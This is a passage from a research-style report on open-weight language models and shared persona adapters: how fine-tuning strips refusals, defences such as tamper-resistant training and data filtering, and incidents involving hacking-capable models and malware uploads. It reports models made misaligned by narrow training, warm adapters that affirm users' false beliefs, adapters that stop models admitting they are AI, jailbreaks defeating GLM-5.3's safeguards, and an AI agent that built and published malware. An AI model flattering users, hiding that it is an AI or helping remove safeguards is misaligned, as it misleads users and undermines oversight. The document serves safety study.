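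Size still limits who can retrain a model like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Lermen and colleagues estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model needs at least 35 gigabytes of graphics memory at 4 bits per weight. At that rate, Kimi K3 would need about 1,400 gigabytes, far more than any home computer has. A hobbyist could not train an adapter for it at home, but a company or a well-funded group could rent the hardware. Other people with access to large machines could then use the adapter.

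### Training a model to resist tampering

The most direct defence is to make the safeguards hard to train away. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) proposes a method for this called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The work focuses mainly on dangerous knowledge, with a smaller experiment on refusals.

TAR rehearses the attack before the model's release. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard that suppresses the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Then the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model to get that knowledge back, checks how well the simulated attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will do worse. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

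λ₁ · average of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack. L₁ is high if the attacked model has recovered what the developer wanted to suppress, and L₂ is high if the unattacked model has become worse at ordinary text. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two.

The definition of L₁ mattered. An earlier method had rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's errors. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the errors rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack (updates to the weights), but the attacker then quickly recovered. Rewarding the model for being uncertain after the attack, as if it were guessing, worked better. With this change, the simulated attacks eventually failed from beginning to end.

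They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked it in up to 26 ways, by default with 500 steps of fine-tuning each, compared with 64 in the rehearsals. The test was a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The average scores were:

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attacks | Best earlier method, after attacks |
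|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

Attackers recovered most of the suppressed knowledge from models protected by earlier methods, but little from those protected by TAR. However, TAR lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average, and by 12.6 points in the biology version. Few developers would accept such a loss, because they advertise their models on scores like these.

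TAR also has two weaknesses that matter for adapters. First, it protected unevenly against LoRA-type fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues thought later work could easily fix this, and showed that developers can patch particular weaknesses by rehearsing them. Second, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that modest changes to an attack could defeat TAR. The paper also warned that durability tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. I think this warning applies to any defence that rehearses attacks, because the developer has to choose which attacks to rehearse and the attacker can then pick a different one.

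TAR's other weakness is that the version meant to preserve refusals barely worked. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Its score for general conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR was much better at hiding knowledge than at preserving refusals, perhaps because an attacker needs to teach the model very little to get harmful answers.

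Lermen and colleagues had suggested the more modest goal of guaranteeing that a model will withstand LoRA fine-tuning up to a certain rank. That would be useful to a hub, which can read an adapter's rank from its files. TAR does not provide such a guarantee, and even a reliable guarantee would not stop people from using a higher rank or fine-tuning the whole model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

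Removing a model's refusals gives users access only to what the model has already learned. Developers can therefore filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that an attacker who removes the refusals must also find that material and train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions filtered text related to biological threats out of training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the subject. They remained substantially resistant to learning it through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the amount in two thousand books. Defences added after pretraining failed with less than a tenth as much training.

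The comparison with the ten examples Qi and colleagues needed is rough, because the steps differ in size and the tests measure different things, but the gap is enormous. An attacker can write the examples needed to remove a refusal in an afternoon, whereas restoring missing biology knowledge takes a specialised collection of texts and some idea of which ones matter.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Its low overhead compares very well with TAR's. But a developer must filter the data before pretraining, so the method can't help with the many models people have already downloaded. A company that has already spent heavily on a pretrained model would have to pretrain again on filtered data.

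The protection also has a serious gap, because filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. Persona packages can include background documents for the character to draw on, so a package could supply the missing text without any training. Its maker would need to have the text, and a model that reads a few pages on a subject may still understand it less well than one trained on it. But an assistant that patiently explains a difficult document might provide much of what a novice lacks.

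### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried a related approach on a much larger commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October 2026, with the weights following in November. The model is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier reports that the company traced this to security-related text in the data it used between pretraining and final training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material.

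Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these removals. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

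| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points over Kimi K3, and five sixths of that gain remained. As Maier points out, 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download. Someone who needs a slightly better hacking assistant could use DeepSeek's open-weight model, which scored higher.

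*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) describes tests on three cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The released Kimi model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, so the missing training data was the main barrier to using the model for hacking.

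Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). It probably succeeded, since the model only caught up with a closed one that was several months old. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. That benefit is real, and it makes heavier filtering harder to justify, because a model must be able to find flaws to help fix them.

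It is unclear how much further training the removals can withstand, because Moonshot's comparison covers the model only as released. An attacker would need to regain at most 9.5 points on the test to match the unfiltered version, and anyone with suitable security exercises and enough hardware could try. It is also unclear how much the removals reduce the model's ability to do legitimate programming. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, which is close to the best closed models, but accounts of the launch give no score for the unfiltered version.

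Kimi and *Deep Ignorance* don't show whether filtering works in general, because the models were trained differently and the subjects differ. Moonshot started from an existing model that had already learned from whatever was in Kimi K3's pretraining data, while the *Deep Ignorance* models were never trained on the text that was filtered out. Much of the relevant biology consists of specialised facts that a developer can remove without much effect on anything else, whereas hacking draws on a general understanding of how programs work, which a good coding model needs anyway. Lermen and colleagues noted in 2023 that filtering does not address abilities with both good and bad uses. I therefore expect filtering to keep working better for biology than for hacking, even if a developer applied it from the beginning of pretraining.

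### Harms that need no special knowledge

Many of the harmful things a persona adapter might do require no rare knowledge. Lermen and colleagues printed answers from their adapted model that include advice on manipulating a partner who wants to leave and a fake newspaper article claiming that smoking carries no real health risks. Any model trained on ordinary novels and newspapers could write both. It could also play a companion character that encourages a lonely user to cut off friends, or one that plays along with a user's delusions.

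Developers can't filter descriptions of jealousy, lies and cruelty out of training data the way they can filter out virology papers, because these descriptions appear in so much of what people write about each other. A model trained without them would also be bad at writing fiction and at advising people who are being mistreated. For harms that draw on this material, developers have to rely on the model's learned judgement about when to refuse. Makers of persona adapters retrain that judgement whether they mean to or not, since even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

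## Can an adapter make a model less safe when its maker did not intend it?

Yes. Training on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, and a persona adapter can make a model flatter its users, get more facts wrong or stop admitting that it is an AI. The size of these effects depends on the character, the base model and the training data, and some harmless fine-tuning leaves refusals intact.

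### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues, who undid most refusals with ten harmful examples, also fine-tuned the same two models on data that no moderator would object to. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct consists of questions and answers about images. After one pass through each collection, Qi and colleagues put their 330 harmful requests to the models again. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness score rose every time:

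| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0%, 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because each collection has its own system prompt. These collections do much less damage than openly harmful data. The Llama figures again come from fine-tuning the whole model.

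Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the loss of safety. The model may forget its safety training because nothing in the new data reinforces it. Or the data, in which the model always does what the user asks, may make it more helpful but less cautious. Larger updates to the weights generally made the loss worse, as did fewer examples per update. Hobbyists often use few examples per update because a gaming graphics card has little memory.

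The loss was also uneven. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others in both models, so a maker who tried a few questions about bombs might not notice the loss. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. With 250 of these examples added to Alpaca, the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was still 22.1%.

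Later studies have found the same problem in other kinds of model and shown that the choice of harmless examples matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers degraded a model's safety by training it on harmless examples selected because the model processes them much like harmful ones. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training three audio models on harmless recordings chosen in this way raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to as much as 87%. That is close to a worst case, because few people would choose their data like this, but a maker who collects a villain's dialogue may include such examples unintentionally.

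Other harmless training has left refusals largely unchanged. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer, and the warm models refused about as many harmful requests as the originals. Four were open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, trained with LoRA adapters. Refusals may have held up because the training answers kept the content of real chatbot replies and changed only the tone, which would have preserved any refusals among them. The test, AdvBench, uses plainly worded harmful requests, so it might not reveal that a model had become easier to trick.

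### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect was weaker in most of the open-weight models they tried.

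Two controls helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the assistant's deception seems to have made the difference. The misaligned models still refused most plainly harmful requests, unlike models trained to comply with them, so a test of refusals could have missed the change.

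Training data can make a model less safe without being malicious. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, training on wrong answers to maths questions made models show "evil" traits, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. A careless maker could easily include such answers in a dataset. Anthropic reversed the unwanted traits after training by suppressing the matching internal signals, but this made the model less capable.

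More training may not fully repair the damage either. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from an image-reading model that had been narrowly fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter. When asked about a picture, the model described an unrelated skydiving scene, and an AI judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless data, the model produced a judgmental, stereotyped description that scored 55. This single example shows only that the repair can be incomplete.

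### Does training select a persona that is already there?

A popular explanation, which researchers at Anthropic call the persona selection model, is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of author, including honest experts, con artists and fictional villains, because it has to predict text by millions of people. Training it as a chatbot then makes it favour one of these, a helpful assistant. If later examples show the assistant slipping flaws into someone's code, the model becomes more likely to imitate the kind of author who would do that, including the rest of that author's behaviour. This would explain why the security class made such a difference, since someone helping a teacher might write the same code as a saboteur but would be a different kind of character.

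Research on models' internal activity gives some support to the idea that an adapter can make a model less safe unintentionally. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted directions in that activity for many character types. The main direction of difference between them reflected how far the model was acting as its usual assistant, and a similar direction existed in models that had only been pretrained. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to identify as something else. Movement along this direction during a conversation also predicted when models would behave harmfully. Persona adapters often move a model away from its usual assistant on purpose, but these experiments changed the model's activity while it ran and did not use adapters.

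Giving a model a role also seems to change behaviour that the role was not built to change. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used ready-made directions for a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They compared these with a direction built from about 2,000 labelled examples of sycophantic and honest answers. On average, the role directions achieved 68% of that direction's reduction on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B, although they were made without any examples of sycophancy. However, the comparison covers only three roles, all chosen for being critical.

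In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found that the layout of personality traits inside a model stays much the same after fine-tuning makes it misaligned. This fits the idea that training shifts a model among characters it has already learned rather than creating a new one.

The explanation also has problems. GPT-4o gave normal answers to most of Betley's questions even after the insecure-code training, which is odd if training had made it play a villain. Perhaps training made the villain only somewhat more likely, but then the theory fits almost any rate of bad behaviour. The theory is also better at explaining results than predicting them, because a set of examples could suggest many different authors and the theory doesn't predict which one the model will imitate. A simpler explanation for some of the safety loss is that training may weaken the single refusal signal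 that Arditi and colleagues found, whatever character the model is playing.

### Emergent alignment

If narrow bad behaviour spreads, narrow good behaviour might too. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested this on Mistral 7B. They first fine-tuned the pretrained model only to be helpful, and it gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then trained it on 500 examples of helpfulness and 500 of safe answers.

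A larger model produced the safe answers by criticising and rewriting harmful ones according to one of four constitutions. Three came from schools of ethics: consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties and prohibitions; and virtue ethics, which judges them by what a person of good character would do. The fourth described an assistant that takes its goals from humans. For each constitution, Del Pinal and colleagues trained one version of the model on safety examples from a wide range of subjects, one only on harassment, and one only on illegal acts. They removed any examples in the two narrower sets that overlapped with a subject they planned to test. The harassment set, for instance, contained nothing about weapons.

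All the narrowly trained models became much safer on every subject, including those left out of their training. Even the worst had a rate of harmful answers about 56 percentage points lower than the helpful-only model's. They were still less safe than the broadly trained models. Virtue ethics was the best constitution with broad training, but consequentialism was best when the examples covered only harassment.

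A single refusal signal could explain this too, since training a model to refuse harassment might strengthen its refusals in general. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. The consequentialist models agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with fixed moral rules, and the deontological models did the opposite, even after training on one narrow subject. This is better evidence that the models had learned a particular outlook, although the rewritten answers may have carried traces of each constitution's wording, which a model could imitate without adopting a character. The results for the other two constitutions are weaker evidence, because the original model already agreed with virtue ethics and the subordinate models matched their expected profile less well.

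The results come from one 7-billion-parameter model with no earlier safety training. A persona maker usually starts from a chat model that already refuses most harmful requests, so its safety can improve less and decline further than the tested model's could.

### Role-play training and refusals

The most direct evidence on characters comes from Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025). In *Beware of Your Po!*, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on 95 characters from an existing role-play dataset. The original model refused 98.5% of AdvBench's harmful requests, and the role-play models refused 74.8% on average.

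Refusal rates varied widely by character. The version trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of the requests, and Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. Stephen Hawking refused 88.9% and Queen Catherine 94.0%. Villains generally refused less, but even Hawking's training lowered the model's refusal rate by about ten percentage points. These figures count only refusals, so they don't distinguish a menacing joke in reply to a question about explosives from real instructions.

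Zhao and colleagues also developed a way to protect refusals during role-play training. For a request x and its answer y in the training data, they compare how likely two prompted copies of the model are to give that answer. One copy has instructions to play the character (π_role), and the other has unsafe instructions as well (π_unsafe). They treat an example as risky if

log[π_role(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] < log[π_unsafe(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

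where π_ref is the original model without either prompt. Since π_ref is on both sides, this just means that the unsafe copy is the more likely of the two to give the answer. Training then teaches the character from all the examples but adds a penalty, on the risky ones, for moving away from the original model's behaviour. This rule marked 41% of Gaston's examples as risky and 20% of Hawking's. An example can be risky in this sense without containing anything harmful. Gaston's were mostly abrasive and exaggerated in style.

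The method worked fairly well on three models. The table shows the average refusal rate for ten characters on three sets of harmful requests:

| Base model | Original | Ordinary role-play training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The models played their characters about as well with the penalty as without it. These figures are again for fine-tuning whole models, but Zhao and colleagues report that their method also beat the alternatives with LoRA adapters. Existing protections were less dependable. With one of them, Vaccine, Gemma refused 71.6% of requests, far fewer than with no protection.

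The ordinary training had a different effect on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Llama's average resistance to five kinds of jailbreak fell from 78.8% to 46.1%, while Qwen's and Gemma's rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models had become worse at reading requests hidden in ciphers or computer code, in which case part of the apparent gain in safety was a loss of ability.

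None of these models has more than 9 billion parameters, so the results are relevant to hobbyists but don't show how much safety a far larger model would lose.

### Warm characters and false beliefs

The warm models that kept their refusals became less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues had another model rewrite the chatbot's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content. After training on the rewritten conversations, the five models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical knowledge, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase across all tasks was 7.4 points.

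Published summaries give larger numbers. The abstract of the 2025 version lists increases of 10 to 30 points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), announcing the *Nature* version, say the chatbots became up to 30% less accurate. These larger figures must describe particular models or conditions, so 7.4 points is a better guide to the typical loss.

The gap widened when users were wrong or upset. When a user's question included a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points. Lonely or distressed people may be more likely than most to seek out a warm companion, and would then get the least reliable answers.

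Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any fine-tuning would have done this. They trained two of the models, Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Scores on general knowledge and maths also barely changed after warmth training, except that the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. So the warm style itself seems to be responsible. A system prompt asking for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, which suggests that a text character card carries some of the same risk.

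This result is the most troubling for makers of companion personas, because they mean well, their training data contain nothing harmful, and a refusal test would not reveal the problem.

### Adjusting personality traits

Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) studied personality more systematically in *Persona Cartography*. They adapted the method Maiya and colleagues used for their eleven personas, training one adapter to strengthen and one to suppress each of the Big Five traits, a standard set in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but ran most of the safety tests only on Llama 3.1 8B.

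Suppressing agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests. This was the most surprising effect, since a less agreeable model might be expected to refuse more. It probably happened because the training description of agreeableness included altruism and concern for others as well as trust and compliance. Strengthening the trait made jailbreaks less successful, but the model also refused more harmless requests and apologised more often when a user wrongly said it had made a mistake. Adding the conscientiousness adapter kept most of the protection against jailbreaks with few extra refusals of harmless requests, so combining personas can also make a model safer.

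When Gemma 3 27B was given impossible puzzles, the unmodified model's replies expressed increasing frustration over eight turns, at one point including a plea for the nightmare to stop. The neuroticism adapter increased this frustration, while the adapter for the opposite trait reduced it. Reversing the sign of the neuroticism adapter, so that it subtracted what it had added, also reduced the frustration.

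Someone could therefore download an adapter that makes a model more caring, reverse its sign and quite possibly get a model that complies with more harmful requests. The strength of the adapters also matters. Llama usually kept its general knowledge with five trait adapters running at once if their combined strength was less than about twice that of a single adapter. Above that, its scores were much more likely to fall.

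Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter, with instructions not to change any of the five traits. It still made Llama more likely to apologise for mistakes it hadn't made, by almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did. Something in the training process itself had changed the model. This doesn't fit easily with the persona selection account, because the maker hadn't asked for a new character, though the process may have selected one anyway.

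Other results fit the account better. The trait adapters still worked when Baines and colleagues reduced them to rank 1, the lowest possible, as one might expect if the model had already learned the trait and the adapter only had to steer the model towards it. With rewritten instructions, some adapters also worked on a model trained only on text from before 1930, so its training data included nothing about AI assistants.

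### Admitting to being an AI

Few studies test whether a persona adapter stops a model from saying that it is an AI, but a small public experiment shows how this could happen by accident. In *Weird-SFT Religious Behavioral-Attribute LoRA Adapters*, AtakanTekparmak trained adapters on sets of about 90 first-person statements about a devout person's diet, dress, prayer times, money and conduct. The statements never named the religion or expressed its values. The experiment covered six religions, a mixture of all six, a secular control and a shuffled control, with three training runs of each, for a total of 27 adapters.

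In six of the seven religious groups, the model stopped describing itself as an AI and answered as a human believer when asked general questions about its outlook. Three runs per group on a 4-billion-parameter model are too few to establish how common this is, and AtakanTekparmak describes the work as a screening exercise. But the mechanism is easy to understand, because training a model on sentences like "I fast on Fridays" also trains it to talk as though it had a body. Many persona datasets are full of such sentences.

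### What a maker's stated purpose reveals

A maker's description of a character gives some indication of an adapter's risks. The villains in Zhao's experiment lost more of their refusals than the scientists and queens did, so it would make sense to test a Freddy Krueger adapter first. But the description is a poor guide to the adapter's other effects. A hub that checked only whether an adapter was meant to be harmful would approve the warm companion that agrees with false beliefs, the believer who no longer admits to being an AI, and the control adapter that was supposed to leave the personality unchanged. It might also reject a villain whose maker had protected the model's refusals, even though a novelist could use it without much risk.

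Screening for openly harmful traits would have a similar gap. *PERSONA* (2026), which studies changing a model's personality by adjusting its internal activity, reports that safety-trained models resist directly harmful traits but still take on some risky ones.

An adapter's name can mislead users even when its maker didn't intend it to. hasiburrahman's *personality-vectors-ckpt* contains adapters for two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with labels such as "evil_normal", "evil_misaligned_2" and "sycophancy_normal". The model card details the training settings but includes no test results and doesn't explain how the "normal" and "misaligned" versions behave. Someone who downloads "evil_normal" could reasonably guess that it is either evil or the harmless comparison.

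An effect measured on one base model also may not carry over to another. The same ten characters lowered Llama's refusal rate by 22 points and Gemma's by less than 7. A maker who wants to know what an adapter does therefore has to test it on the base model, and at the strength, that people will use. The tests also need to cover flattery, accuracy and honesty about being an AI, because a model can refuse all the requests it refused before and still tell a grieving user that a false belief is true.

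## What harm have shared personas and modified models done?

Little public evidence links serious harm to a shared persona adapter or an uncensored model. The clearest incidents on Hugging Face involve malware that uploaders disguised as models. Tests show that open-weight models can now help with serious hacking, but most of that ability comes from the base models. Characters that imitate real people or act as companions give good reason to worry, though very little is known about the ones people run at home.

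### Marginal risk

One way to judge a shared file is by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), a US government report, compares the risks of open-weight models with those of other existing technologies, including closed models, to avoid restricting open models more than equally risky alternatives. NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future.

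The comparison is narrower for an adapter because its base model is already public. Suppose a fraudster uses an uncensored model to write a phishing email. Without it, the fraudster could have reworded the request for the ordinary model, tried a different model, copied an old phishing email from the web, or removed the ordinary model's refusals, which now takes a single command. If any of these would have worked as well, the uncensored model's marginal risk in this case was close to zero, however much money the victim lost.

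The harm depends on the user's skill. Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, for the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and handing out ready-made models on a mass scale.

Marginal risk can also mislead when people apply it to one file at a time, because a single upload may add almost no risk even when the whole supply adds a good deal. If a hub already has a hundred uncensored versions of a model, one more would hardly make it more dangerous, and the same is true of nearly every version already there. But if all hundred disappeared, people who can't make their own would lose access.

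The comparison also goes out of date. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a similar estimate. It matched the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model, to those of a closed Anthropic model from February. So an uncensored open model can give an attacker roughly the abilities the best closed models had half a year earlier, without a company monitoring its use.

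### Cyberattacks

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, and it later published the weights. Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model in training for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model also became better than Z.ai intended at exploiting them, and more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks. The journalists Baptista and Chen give Z.ai's comparison with Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations:

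| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Open models had been much weaker a month earlier. When the UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it failed to run code of its own choosing on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The strongest closed models, with safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

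Anthropic tested how well GLM-5.3 resists misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Stokel-Walker reports that 12% of GLM-5.3's attempts to write exploits for known browser flaws succeeded in Anthropic's tests. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after Anthropic's researchers removed its safety restrictions.

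A 12% success rate can still be useful to an attacker, who can run the model repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one working exploit 72% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since failures are likely to cluster on the harder flaws. These flaws were also already known, and people who keep their browsers up to date are usually protected against them.

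The full-compliance result measures how often the model complies with harmful requests, not how well it carries them out, and it makes removing the safeguards look more important than it is. Simple tricks already worked at least 64% of the time with the safeguards in place. Audnai, a Hugging Face account that publishes modified models, advertises a version of GLM-5.3 that still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests, so an attacker with a good trick and the original model might do just as well. Most of the danger came from Z.ai publishing the weights. An uncensored copy mainly saves the attacker the trouble of finding a trick and using it every time. That could matter a good deal for an automated agent, which may send thousands of requests and stall whenever the model refuses one.

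Marginal risk also depends on the task. dealignai, which made another GLM-5.3 derivative, claims that the model produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types) in its tests. Keylogger code has been easy to find online for decades, but working exploits for a modern browser are much harder to find.

Documented attacks are scarcer than test results. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but an attacker can build such an agent on an unmodified model. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it is to trick GLM-5.2 into helping them. If so, they have little need for an uncensored version.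 The 411 malicious applications that 10a Labs counted on GitHub do use or recommend uncensored models, but that doesn't show that anyone has used the applications in an attack.

Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Open Character Training*, argued in autumn 2026 that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Lambert expected more security incidents, but thought risk would accelerate rather than jump suddenly. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this view but admitted being nervous about it. In one of Lambert's examples, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, though a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

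Lambert's argument relies on public evidence, which is likely to be incomplete. Anthropic can search its own records when it suspects someone has used Claude for an attack, but nobody has such records for a model on a criminal's own machine. People can also seldom tell from malware which model wrote it.

The larger fears are still conjecture. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe imagines criminals managing teams of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them with only occasional supervision. Models with GLM-5.3's skills make this plausible. But Saxe points out elsewhere that for several years AI has been able to help deceive people, and attackers have not completely changed how they work.

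### Malware disguised as models

Some uploads harm the people who download them. On 26 November 2026 a security researcher called Root0ne scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). One account had uploaded two of them as "uncensored" models. Each file had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program appended after the model's weights. The program would give an attacker remote control of a computer.

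Not every download produced a victim, because some will have come from automated systems or from people who never ran the hidden program. Five repositories in more than three million is also a tiny share, though a scan can only detect what it was designed to find.

Two days earlier, another account had published a fake "tuned" version of a small Llama model whose files stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog traced the upload to an AI agent, which had tested the malware on its own machine and published its own secrets. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

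In these cases the model was only bait, and removing refusals had nothing to do with the harm. The label "uncensored" works well as bait because people who want such a model are used to downloading files from strangers. None of these files was a persona adapter, but persona adapters would work as bait in the same way.

### Imitating real people

The best-documented abuse of real people with shared adapters involves image adapters for sexual deepfakes. Text personas have attracted less attention, but the tools for making them are easy to find. acnlabs' *persona-model-trainer* belongs to a set of packages advertised as a way to turn a person into a model. One package gathers chat logs, documents and public posts and extracts a personality from them, and another stores the material. The trainer then fine-tunes a small model on both the raw messages and the extracted personality, producing an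 adapter and versions that can run on a home computer. acnlabs describes the result as a model that "is the person" and needs no prompting or cloud service.

An adapter trained on someone's messages can pick up their favourite phrases and some facts about their life, but it can't learn anything they didn't write down and will make up the rest. southglory found that even a fictional character depended more on the system prompt than on the adapter. The imitation may still be good enough to upset or deceive someone who knew the person.

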